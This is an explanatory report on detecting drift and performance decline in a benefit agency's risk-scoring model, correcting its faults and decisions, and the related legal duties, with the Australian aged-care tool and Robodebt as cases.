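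The agency monitors the inputs that changed the error rate most when it corrupted or reweighted the trial files. It also monitors the model's score, which combines the inputs using the model's own weights. The score can't replace the separate inputs because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, two changes can push it in opposite directions and leave its average unchanged.

Du Pisanie and colleagues set a detector's limit by simulating what chance alone produces. They draw many artificial batches from the old shares, calculate the detector's result for each and take the value that only 5% exceed. For four groups and 10,000 applications a month, the agency's limit for PSI would be about 0.0008. Almost every real month would probably exceed it, since no city's applicants stay exactly the same.

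Potgieter and colleagues instead test whether the change is larger than the organisation can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category. In the agency's worst case, the shares of platform workers and the self-employed each rise by five points while those of employees and pensioners each fall by five. This raises the error rate by 1.7 points, within the tolerance of three. The agency's operating range already contains more useful limits of this kind, which are maximum shares of 18% for platform workers and 21% for the self-employed. The tilted mix exceeds both, even though its PSI is below 0.2.

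### What to do when an alarm goes off

When the detector finds drift in the inputs, the model can't be retrained on the new applications right away because they don't have outcome labels yet. If the detector triggered retraining automatically on the day of the alarm, the training software would use the old labelled files again. Waiting for labels would take about three months.

The alarm also doesn't show what kind of change has happened. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to everybody's file. Customers look riskier, although nothing about them has changed. Yurdakul (2018) writes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that a high PSI in banking may lead to an internal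 investigation of the reasons or an audit by the Federal Reserve. Naveed and colleagues found that tools largely automate detection and reporting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

The absence of an alarm also does not mean that the model is working. None of these detectors would react to the council's new rules on business costs, which raise the error rate without changing the applicants' files.

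Automatic retraining does the most damage when a pipeline fault caused the change in the data. In the month when the payroll link failed, half of the 2,000 applicants with a recorded income of zero actually earned €1,000. A model retrained on that month's data would learn to treat a recorded zero as a mixture of people with no income and people with a wage. Once somebody repaired the link, every zero would be genuine again, and the retrained model would misjudge the applicants who have no income.

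## Detecting a fall in performance

The city agency can find out whether the system handled an application correctly about three months after it arrives. Its 200 random checks a month cover one in 45 of the unflagged applications. If the agency adds 22 flagged applications, drawn at the same rate, it has a representative sample of all applicants, with 222 labelled cases a month, or about 51 a week. In a normal week the system handles about five of these wrongly. In some weeks it will get eight or nine wrong by chance, so the agency needs a rule for telling chance variation from a real decline.

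### Why weekly tests mislead

Repeating a test every week increases the number of false alarms, just as testing many inputs at once does. If each weekly test of the error rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes is 93%. The average number of false alarms in such a year is 2.6.

Pooling all the cases since launch and retesting them each week doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary lower bound that should be too high only 10% of the time. The bound met that rate at any single sample size. But when they recalculated it after every new case, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once quickly exceeded 10%.

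The agency could divide its 5% allowance among all future tests. If it gives half to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, the tenth test gets 0.005%. Shares in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrink more slowly, but the 52nd test still gets only about 0.001%. Both divisions keep the total within 5%, but later tests need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Both are also stricter than necessary, because they ignore the fact that each week's test uses nearly the same data as the previous week's.

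A *confidence sequence* avoids this. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each new case, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one, but the agency can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

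### An alarm for harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas build their alarm from two such bounds. The agency first needs an upper bound on the system's original error rate. Suppose it sets aside 2,000 trial-month files for this, having used the others to choose the model's threshold, and the system handled 10% of them wrongly. The true rate could be higher, so the agency adds a margin from *Hoeffding's inequality*,

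margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of files and δ the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With n = 2,000 and δ = 2.5%, the margin is three percentage points and the upper bound is 13%.

The agency then calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since launch and updates it with every new labelled case. The bound comes from a confidence sequence and has a 2.5% chance of ever exceeding the true average. The agency tolerates another three points, so it raises an alarm when the lower bound passes 10 + 3 + 3 = 16%.

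If both bounds are correct and the true error rate has risen by no more than three points, the lower bound can't pass 16%. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5% over the system's whole life. This limit holds only if the cases are independent and the measure of error has a maximum, but the data can change in any way and keep changing.

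Hoeffding's margin is larger than necessary because it doesn't depend on how rare errors are. An exact bound for right-or-wrong outcomes would add only about 1.4 points and lower the alarm line to 14.4%. In the researchers' simulations, bounds that adapt to the variability of the data also detected harm after fewer cases. If the agency only wants to know whether the error rate is above a fixed 13%, it can leave out the reference files and compare the lower bound with 13%.

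Unlike the drift detectors, this alarm does not go off when a change is harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted pictures of handwritten digits in several ways and set a tolerance of ten points. Shifting the digits within the frame was the only distortion that consistently raised an alarm, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. They also tried a test for any change in a stable stream of data. It behaved much the same during a harmless slow drift as during a harmful one, and the evidence from such a test can fade as the changed data become normal.

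### When old results hide a new failure

The lower bound tracks an average since launch, which becomes slower to react as good results accumulate. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 20%. After k more weeks the average is

(40 × 10% + k × 20%) / (40 + k)

and it takes 18 weeks to rise above 13%. By then the system has made more than 4,000 additional wrong decisions. That is before any statistical margin. The average would need 61 weeks to pass the 16% line, and each week's labels arrive three months late.

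One remedy is to start a new test regularly and raise an alarm when any of them does. A test that began after the jump has no earlier good weeks to outweigh. The agency gives up the lifetime guarantee, because if it keeps starting tests, one of them will eventually give a false alarm, but it can still limit how often this happens. If each test has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm and a new test starts every month, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method and shows that it detects larger rises in the error rate sooner, on average.

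### Betting against the error limit

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, drop the average and test whether the error rate was above a fixed limit at any moment. They treat the test as a series of bets. The monitor starts with €1 of imaginary money and bets on each case that the error rate is above the limit. After each case it multiplies its money by

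1 + λ × (z − ε)

where ε is the limit, z is 1 if the system was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 13% and λ = 0.6, a wrong decision multiplies the money by 1.522 and a right one by 0.922. If the error rate is exactly 13%, the monitor neither gains nor loses on average, and at a lower rate it loses. The chance that its €1 ever grows to €20 is then at most one in 20, so the agency can raise an alarm at €20 and keep the risk of a false alarm within 5%.

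If the true error rate is 20%, the money grows by about 1.9% per case and reaches €20 after roughly 157 cases. That is about three weeks of the agency's sample, provided the monitor starts when the error rate jumps.

A monitor that starts earlier can be very slow to react. With the same fixed bet, it loses about 3% per case while the error rate is 10%. After 40 weeks at that rate it has almost nothing left, and would need well over a year at 20% to recover. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the bet to past results and bet nothing while the observed average is below the limit. They can also calculate that average over a *sliding window* of recent cases. With a window of 200, the agency's monitor would start betting after about 60 cases at the new rate. A shorter window makes the monitor react faster but also more likely to mistake a chance run of errors for a decline.

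The researchers tested the method on photographs with a growing share of unfamiliar objects, satellite images from later years than the training data, and readings from a deteriorating ship's turbine. The plain running average followed the true error rate well but gave too many false alarms. The betting method kept false alarms under control, and on the satellite and turbine data it detected the fall in performance faster than the other methods that did so. The plain average had no confidence bounds, so its false alarms are not evidence against the full procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

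An alarm from this test means the error rate was above the limit at some point, but it may since have fallen back below it. The agency should look at the latest cases before it acts.

### Many machine labels and a few true ones

More labels would speed up any of these tests, but each one costs the agency an investigation. *Prediction-powered* monitoring adds labels from a second model and uses the true labels to correct them. The estimate is

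error rate = machine estimate on unchecked cases + (true rate − machine estimate) on checked cases

Suppose a second model, which processes applicants' documents in full, classifies 4.3% of the unflagged applications as containing an error. In the 200 that staff checked, the model's error rate is 6%, while staff find errors in 5%. The model overestimates by one point, so the corrected figure is 3.3%, or about 300 missed errors. The staff results alone would have given an estimate of 450. The model's rate is higher for the checked files than for all unflagged applications, which suggests that the sample happened to contain unusually many errors.

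*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The true labels remove the second model's bias, so the limit on false alarms holds however bad that model is. The model's quality affects only the speed of detection. The method multiplies the model's estimates by a reliance factor, recalculated from past data, which falls towards zero if the estimates are unrelated to the truth.

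In the experiments each step supplied one true label and 15 machine labels:

| Task | Error passed the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with machine labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Small language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The machine labels shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first task and an eighth in the second. Better labelling models helped more. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest. These gains are modest for 15 extra labels per step. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an agency with a 5% limit would wait longer. The method still tracks the average since launch.

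Machine labels can slow detection because the corrected estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and the confidence bound has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show, for a simplified case, that the method is faster only if the labels reduce random variation enough to make up for the wider range.

If the agency used its own model to label the data, the labels would match every decision the model had made, and no errors would appear. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the model's stated confidence instead of its yes-or-no answers, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

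The true labels must come from the same population as the machine labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) deliberately broke this condition in a test on images, and the confidence intervals became unreliable until the researchers reweighted the labelled cases. An agency that used only flagged files to correct its labeller would break the same condition.

### Estimates without any new labels

For the first three months after a change, the agency has no new labels. It can then estimate the error rate only by making an assumption about what has changed.

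*Importance weighting* reweights old files to match a new mix of applicants, as the agency did with the trial month's files before launch. With dozens of inputs, too many for a table of group shares, the agency can get the weights from a classifier like the one used to detect drift, trained on equal numbers of old and new files. If the classifier gives an old file an 80% probability of being new, the file's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

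The method assumes input drift but no concept drift. Statisticians call this assumption *covariate shift*, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces it to Shimodaira in 2000. After the council's change to the rules on business costs, every weight would be 1, so the estimate would stay at 10% even though the true error rate had risen.

Large weights also make the estimate less precise. If platform workers grew from 10% to half of all applicants, the 10,000 reference files would carry about as much information as 3,600 equally weighted ones. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that weighting is inefficient even when the weights are correct, and proposes combining it with a model that predicts the error from the inputs.

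The opposite assumption is *label shift*, in which outcomes become more or less common but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose the share of applications with a material error rises from 6% to 9%. The model still catches half of these applications and flags the same share of correct ones, so flags rise from 1,000 to about 1,130 a month and the model's error rate rises to 11.3%. If the agency knew that label shift was the cause, it could estimate the new share of applications with errors from the number of flags. But an influx of platform workers also produces more flags. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) points out that, without prior knowledge, unlabelled data contain no information about how outcomes now relate to inputs.

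Confidence-based methods estimate a model's error rate from its own scores. If a model is on average 90% sure of its decisions, it should be wrong about 10% of the time. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), this holds if the model is *calibrated* on the new data, meaning that it is right as often as its confidence implies. The city agency's scores are already uncalibrated. It flags applications that score above 0.58, but only 30% of those contain an error, when calibrated scores would imply more than 58%. Before using this method, the agency would have to replace each score with the share of applications at that score that contained an error in the trial month.

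*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two ways to estimate a model's error rate from its confidence. The first assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence, so if confidence drops from 91% to 88%, the estimated error rate rises from 10% to 13%. The second counts every case below a confidence threshold as wrong. The agency would set the threshold so that 10% of its reference cases fall below it, matching their error rate. If 14% of new cases then fall below it, the estimated error rate is 14%. Both methods fail if the model stays confident while making more errors.

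*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to detect rising error rates without labels in models that adjust themselves to new data. Suppose the model was uncertain but correct on 5% of applications in the trial month, and is now uncertain about 22%. Its error rate is now at least 22 − 5 = 17%, before allowing for chance. This holds only if the share of uncertain but correct decisions has grown by no more than the current share of confident but wrong ones. A new form that makes honest applications look unusual could break that condition and cause a false alarm.

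The condition held in nearly all of the researchers' experiments. The lasting exception was a model that did not adjust itself, tested under the heaviest image noise. This is a concern for an agency whose model also stays fixed. Checking the condition also requires labels. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, this label-free alarm never went off during the period they studied.

### Which method the agency should use

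| Method | What it relies on | The agency's use |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Similar files still have similar outcomes | Weekly estimate when the case mix changes |
| Confidence-based estimate | Converted scores still match actual error shares | Weekly second estimate |
| Betting test, restarted monthly | Random checks with correct labels | Main alarm |
| Prediction-powered estimate | Random checks and a useful second model | Sharper estimates, after a trial of the second model |
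| Average since launch | Random checks with correct labels | Annual report on performance since launch |

A bad result from a label-free estimate is a reason to check more files at random immediately and to speed up those investigations, but fewer checks are not justified when the estimate is good. Leest and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The failed data link described earlier shows how wrong the estimates can be when those assumptions don't hold.

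The agency also has to decide how many false alarms it can accept. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee against false alarms when late detection does much more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm might take a few days of staff time, while an error rate of 20% means about 230 additional wrong decisions a week. The agency could reasonably allow each monthly test a 10% chance of a false alarm, which still gives at least ten months between false alarms on average.

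### Watching groups as well as the average

Suppose the error rate for platform workers rises from 30% to 45% while the rate for employees falls from 6% to 3%. Because there are five times as many employees, the overall error rate stays at 10% and none of the overall alarms goes off, even though the subgroup gap has grown from 24 to 42 percentage points.

The agency therefore runs a separate betting test for each of its four groups alongside the overall one. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each monitor over time, but not several monitors together. If each of the five tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the combined chance could be up to 25%. To keep the total to at most 5%, the agency allows each test a 1% chance and waits until its money reaches €100 instead of €20. In the earlier example, reaching €100 takes about 242 cases instead of 157.

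The agency can bet on the gap itself by pairing each platform worker in the sample with an employee. A pair scores 1 if the system was wrong only about the platform worker, 0 if it was wrong only about the employee, and 0.5 otherwise. The average score is (1 + gap) / 2, which was 0.62 in the trial month. If the agency tolerates a gap of 29 points, the limit for the average score is 0.645. With a true gap of 42 points and a well-chosen bet, the money would reach €100 after about 150 pairs. Collecting that many pairs takes about two months if the agency oversamples platform workers, as it can in its random checks. For the gap in needless investigations, it can use every flagged application instead of a sample.

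Labels from a second model need the same care, because the model may be accurate overall but misjudge platform workers. The agency therefore has to use checks on platform workers to correct its estimate for that group.

A gap can also shrink because the lower error rate has risen. If the error rate for employees rose from 6% to 20% and the rate for platform workers stayed at 30%, the gap would fall from 24 points to 10, although nobody was better off. The separate test for employees would detect the increase.

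## Finding the cause and correcting the system and its decisions

When an alarm goes off, the city agency has to find out what changed before it can choose a correction.

### Working backwards from the alarm

If the model suddenly flags more applications than usual, staff can trace the change back one step at a time. They might find that flags rose because scores rose, and that scores rose because recorded incomes fell. If the data entering a step look the same as before but the results differ, the change began in that step. In their 2025 paper on causal maps, Leest and colleagues propose software that would automate this search. It would first find the responsible part of the system, so that staff know which team to call, and then the faulty component. It would consider a change in the outside world only after ruling out the organisation's own faults. Leest and colleagues report no test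 of the idea and accept that some searches will end without an answer.

In the month when 2,000 applications show no income instead of the usual 1,000, the agency needs to know whether each request to the payroll register succeeded. Suppose 1,111 of the 10,000 requests failed, and the software recorded all of those incomes as zero. Among the 8,889 successful requests, 889 show no income, which is 10%, as in a normal month. The failed requests explain all the extra zeros. If a factory had closed instead, every request would have succeeded and 20% would show no income. This comparison works only if the failures are unrelated to who the applicants are. If requests fail only for one large employer's staff, the successful requests no longer represent all applicants.

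Staff can also run last month's software on this month's original entries. If it produces different values than the current software did, a change in the software caused the difference. When the records are inconclusive, staff can ask 30 of the applicants with no recorded income for a payslip.

Concept drift can't be detected from the inputs alone, so the agency has to use the random checks. Suppose these show an error rate of 12.4%. The agency reweights the trial month's files to match the current mix of applicants and gets 10%, so the change in mix doesn't explain the rise. A breakdown by group then shows that the rate for the self-employed has risen from 15% to 27%. Staff read the files the model got wrong and find that most involve the council's new rules on business costs. They should also check whether investigators have changed what they accept as proof, as HMRC did, because that can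 change the measured error rate even if the model performs as before.

### Estimating performance when people and pipeline both change

A cause is worth fixing urgently only if it affects decisions. In their 2026 experiments with the music streaming service, Leest and colleagues studied how to estimate that effect before the labels arrive. They treat the data a model receives as the product of two mechanisms. The population determines people's true characteristics and outcomes, and the pipeline turns those characteristics into recorded values.

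They measured performance by the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of actual cases the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The city agency's model has a precision of 30% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 score is 0.375.

Each of the two existing methods they tried assumes that only one mechanism has changed. Importance weighting assumes it was the population. *Optimal transport* assumes that the recorded values moved while the outcomes stayed the same, so it pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old labels. The researchers tried both methods on the drop in users' activity and the failed link described earlier, and on the two together. These are the average errors in the estimated F1 score over 30 draws:

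| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport did badly when behaviour changed because it gave less active users the labels of active users, even though less active users are more likely to cancel. When both mechanisms changed, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

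Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old files whose outcomes are known. The city agency could do this in four steps:

1. It takes the labelled files from the trial month and erases the income in a random 11% of them, the share of requests that failed this month. It fills the gaps with zeros, as the live software does.
2. It reweights the files to match this month's applicants, using only data that the fault didn't affect, such as type of work.
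3. It runs the model on the altered files and compares the results with the known outcomes, which gives an estimate of current performance.
4. It repeats the test with the incomes restored but the new weights kept. The difference is the expected gain from repairing the link.

The researchers tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and on data about streaming subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults, with six kinds of simulated fault. When data were missing, the combined method's F1 estimates on the benchmark datasets were off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. On the streaming data, its error was 0.068, compared with 0.099 and 0.112. On the loan data, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller F1 error than the combined method.

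The estimates of repair gains may be more useful. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, with five faults and labels arriving after 37 days, the most conspicuous fault was often not the most harmful. In week 6, a link to user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a table of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct a mix-up of currency units, though a test that ignored changes in the population estimated that this would do slight harm. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled.

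All this depends on the pipeline recording details such as whether each link succeeded, how old the data were and which software version processed them. The city agency's log already holds the versions and original entries, so the agency needs to add the status of each request and the age of the data. Partial records still help. When four faults occurred at once, the method needed information about only one of them to estimate current performance better than importance weighting on every dataset and measure. But the researchers simulated all the faults and supplied the correct causes, so they didn't test what happens when an engineer blames the wrong component.

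### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it fits | Time needed | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | A pipeline fault | Hours to weeks | A model retrained on the faulty data may get worse |
| Recalibrate the scores | Errors have become more or less common, but the model still ranks files well | About four months | Correct averages can hide poor results for one group |
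| Move the threshold | Too many needless investigations or too many missed errors | One day | Reducing one kind of mistake increases the other |
| Retrain the model | Lasting concept drift | Four to six months | The model can learn from faulty records and create new gaps between groups |
| Return to an earlier version | An update caused the problem | Under an hour | The old version may not work with a new form |
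| Hand cases to people | The model fails for a group that staff can identify | A day to a week | Backlogs build up, and staff have biases of their own |
| Stop the model | The harm is serious and nothing else will work in time | Minutes | Payments stall or errors go unchecked if there is no fallback |

The times are estimates for the invented agency. Recalibration and retraining take months because they need new labels. Recalibrating changes the share of errors attached to each score but not the order of the files, so it can't help if the model no longer ranks the riskiest files first.

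The agency will often need a quick correction to limit the harm and a slower one to remove the cause. After the change in the business-cost rules, staff could choose which self-employed applicants to investigate without using the model's scores. If they read 2,000 files a month for 15 minutes each, this would take 500 hours a month, the work of more than three full-time employees. Meanwhile, the agency can collect labels for a new model. It should try that model on live cases before relying on it, because Amsterdam's correction for nationality worked on old cases but failed in the pilot.

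A correct repair can make a performance measure worse. In week 12 of the streaming simulation, replacing outdated activity data with current data lowered the F1 score because the drop in recall outweighed the gain in precision. A benefit agency should correct false incomes in its files even if the score falls, because employees use those files to decide what people receive. It should then reconsider the threshold.

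### Automatic stops, fallbacks and restarts

Some corrections are too urgent to wait for a meeting. Software can safely take an action by itself if the agency can quickly reverse it and the applicant loses nothing. Withholding a score from a file with missing income data meets both conditions, and so does returning to the previous version when an update fails its tests. Retraining the model or refusing an application doesn't meet both, because either can harm people before anyone has examined the cause.

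For the payroll link, the agency checks requests in batches of 200. Normally 1% fail, or about two per batch, and the software stops scoring the affected files if ten or more fail. If failures are independent, chance alone would cause such a stop about once in 40 years. If 11% of requests start failing, a batch will contain about 22 failures, so the software will usually detect the fault within a day or so. By then the fault will have affected a few dozen files, compared with 1,111 if it continued for a month.

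The fallback is a procedure that works without the failed part. Staff read the files with missing income, which takes about nine hours a day at 15 minutes per file. If the whole model must be stopped, they go back to choosing about 1,000 applications a month by hand, and the agency continues to pay the rest. The agency should rehearse this once a year, because staff who have relied on scores for several years may no longer know how to choose without them. If the agency instead withheld payments while staff investigated, as HMRC did with Child Benefit, families would bear the cost of the fault.

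The agency restarts the scoring only after failures have stayed below 2% for three days, test files have produced the expected results, and the head of benefits has approved the restart in writing. The restart limit is lower than the 5% that stops the scoring, so the model won't keep switching on and off when a link's failure rate hovers around 5%.

*Manage*, voluntary guidance from the American standards institute NIST, takes a similar approach. The guidance, which is under revision, recommends setting thresholds in advance for bypassing or deactivating a system, maintaining backups and establishing criteria for returning the system to use. Reasons for deactivation include a risk above the organisation's tolerance and a problem that nobody can fix in time. NIST also advises preserving materials for later investigation, which engineers might otherwise overwrite in a hurry.

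Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found that automatic responses mainly retrained models or blocked unacceptable output from generative AI. These responses usually carry out a preset action without establishing the cause of the problem. Finding the cause across connected components was the most commonly reported difficulty, in 31 sources, but few sources offered direct help with it.

Of the 78 sources, nine evaluated monitoring in live production, 24 tested an approach or tool offline or in controlled conditions, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. Of those 45, 42 came from outside academic publishing, mainly from websites describing monitoring products. A buyer can't assume that the tools work, though these figures don't show that they fail. Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults to test whether a tool finds their origin. They also suggest that a new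 automatic response should start as a recommendation, then run only with an employee's approval, and run without approval once it has proved correct.

### Legal duties to correct and report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the organisation that developed it, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the Act must immediately make the system comply, or withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the organisations it supplied. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

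Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must usually report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later examination of the causes. A team that wants to repair a fault at once should therefore save a copy of the system and contact the authorities first. In practice, these duties will affect most benefit systems from December 2027.

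The American memorandum M-25-21 requires a federal agency to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, such as testing before use and continued monitoring, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no error rate at which an agency must stop, so an agency could follow all the minimum practices and still keep using a poor model.

### Reopening past decisions

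Repairing a system does nothing for the people it has already treated wrongly. Suppose the city agency's new online form went wrong for a month, and the software read weekly incomes as monthly ones in 20% of the files. The agency has to reopen 2,000 cases. It finds them in its log by searching for the form version and the dates of the fault, then recalculates each score from the original entry:

| With the false income | With the correct income | Files | What the agency does |
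|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | 330 | Ends open investigations and reverses decisions based on the false income |
| Flagged | Flagged | 170 | Checks whether the false income influenced the final decision |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 30 | Reviews the file with the correct income |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 1,470 | Checks the amount paid |

Software can sort the files, but an employee needs to look at all 2,000 because the income may also have determined the payment. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 670 hours, or more than four months of one person's work. If the agency had noticed the fault after a week, it would have had about 470 files to reopen, compared with 12,000 after six months.

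The agency should write to everyone whose decision changes, without waiting for complaints, because many won't know that a wrong income figure caused their investigation. The letter should explain the mistake, give the new decision and say how to appeal. People who were paid late should receive the missing money with interest, and compensation for costs such as overdraft charges. The agency should also write to applicants who gave up during a needless investigation.

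The agency will have overpaid some people because their income looked lower than it was. Recovering the money protects public funds, but it makes applicants pay for the agency's mistake, and they may already have spent the money in good faith. The agency needs a rule on recovery before it sends the letters, and it could write off small sums.

### Australia's aged-care tool

The simplest way to correct a wrong result is to let the person who notices it change it. Australia removed that option in November 2025, when it made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for older people seeking care at home. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* describes how an assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, and a rules-based algorithm sets the funding level. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A result one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and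 A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

Officially, a human delegate makes the decision. But according to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the law requires the delegate to follow a prescribed method, which the algorithm applies. The government wanted consistent results for thousands of people, and it removed the override against expert advice. Aged Care Guide reports that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch.

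By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so they altered 59% of the decisions they ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% is not the tool's error rate, because people who request a review usually have a reason to think their result is wrong. Only a random check of all assessments could establish that rate.

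On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let assessors correct results that understate a person's needs. It would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment (HelloCare, 2026). The governing Labor party opposed the bill and promised its own form of oversight (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). Later that month, the government announced that assessors could refer apparent mistakes to the department.

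In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, called the way the government had introduced these measures "unreasonable" and recommended changing the law to allow overrides (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). He also doubted that the referral procedure was sufficient (UA.News, *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*). In late November a Senate committee again called for an immediate change in the law (Head Topics, *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). The bill had not passed the lower house by July, and the committee's request implies that the law was still unchanged in late November. The government expects the results of an independent review in the first half of 2027.

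When assessors can override the tool, two of them may treat the same needs differently. Requiring a written reason for each override limits this and helps to correct the tool. If assessors overrode 3% of all results but 30% of those for people with motor neurone disease, the department would know which rules to examine first.

### What late correction cost in Robodebt

Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, used annual tax records to look for overpaid benefits. It often divided a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The government could demand repayment of benefits that person had been fully entitled to.

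The scheme began in 2015, and the government conceded only in November 2019 that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Besides refunding that money and cancelling the remaining debts, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Together, the two payments equal more than three-quarters of what it had wrongly collected. The royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

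The government could have stopped using averaging earlier. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. Officials accepted those rulings without appealing but kept using the method on everyone else. When an applicant to the city agency wins an appeal, staff should therefore search the log for other files with the same fault.

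## Letting a system learn after deployment

When the council changes its rules on business costs, the city agency retrains its model on new cases. The rules and the applicants will keep changing, so the agency has to decide how often to retrain and who must approve the result. It can choose between four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model, which nobody changes after launch | The tests from before launch still describe the model in use | The model goes out of date |
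| Retraining on a schedule | Staff can collect labels and plan tests in time | Some updates come too late and others are unnecessary |
| Retraining after an alarm | The model changes only when there is evidence of a problem | The cause may be a pipeline fault, and few new labels exist yet |
| Learning from every case | The model adapts fastest | Bad records take effect before anyone has tested the new version |

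There is good evidence that a locked model can become less accurate over time. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tested a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019. When the model stayed locked, its loss (a measure of error) rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. When a newly trained version replaced it every quarter, the average loss was 0.075. The dates in the records were randomly shifted to protect privacy, which probably made the change look smaller than it was. Feng also tested a model that predicted star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews. The average error of a version trained on reviews from January 2008 and then locked rose from 0.85 stars at first to 1.15 stars later.

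Retraining can also make a model worse. In one of Feng's simulations, the population never changed, but the developer usually retrained on only the latest 150 cases. Most of these updates were harmful because they replaced a model trained on more data with one trained on less.

Retraining can also make a model lose earlier abilities. In neural networks, researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose 400 seasonal hotel workers apply to the city agency every October, and the original model, trained on a full year of files, leads to 40 wrong decisions about them. A model retrained only on files from January to June might lead to 100. A test on spring applications would not reveal the problem. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping older files in the training data, but it has to leave out or relabel files decided under rules no longer in force.

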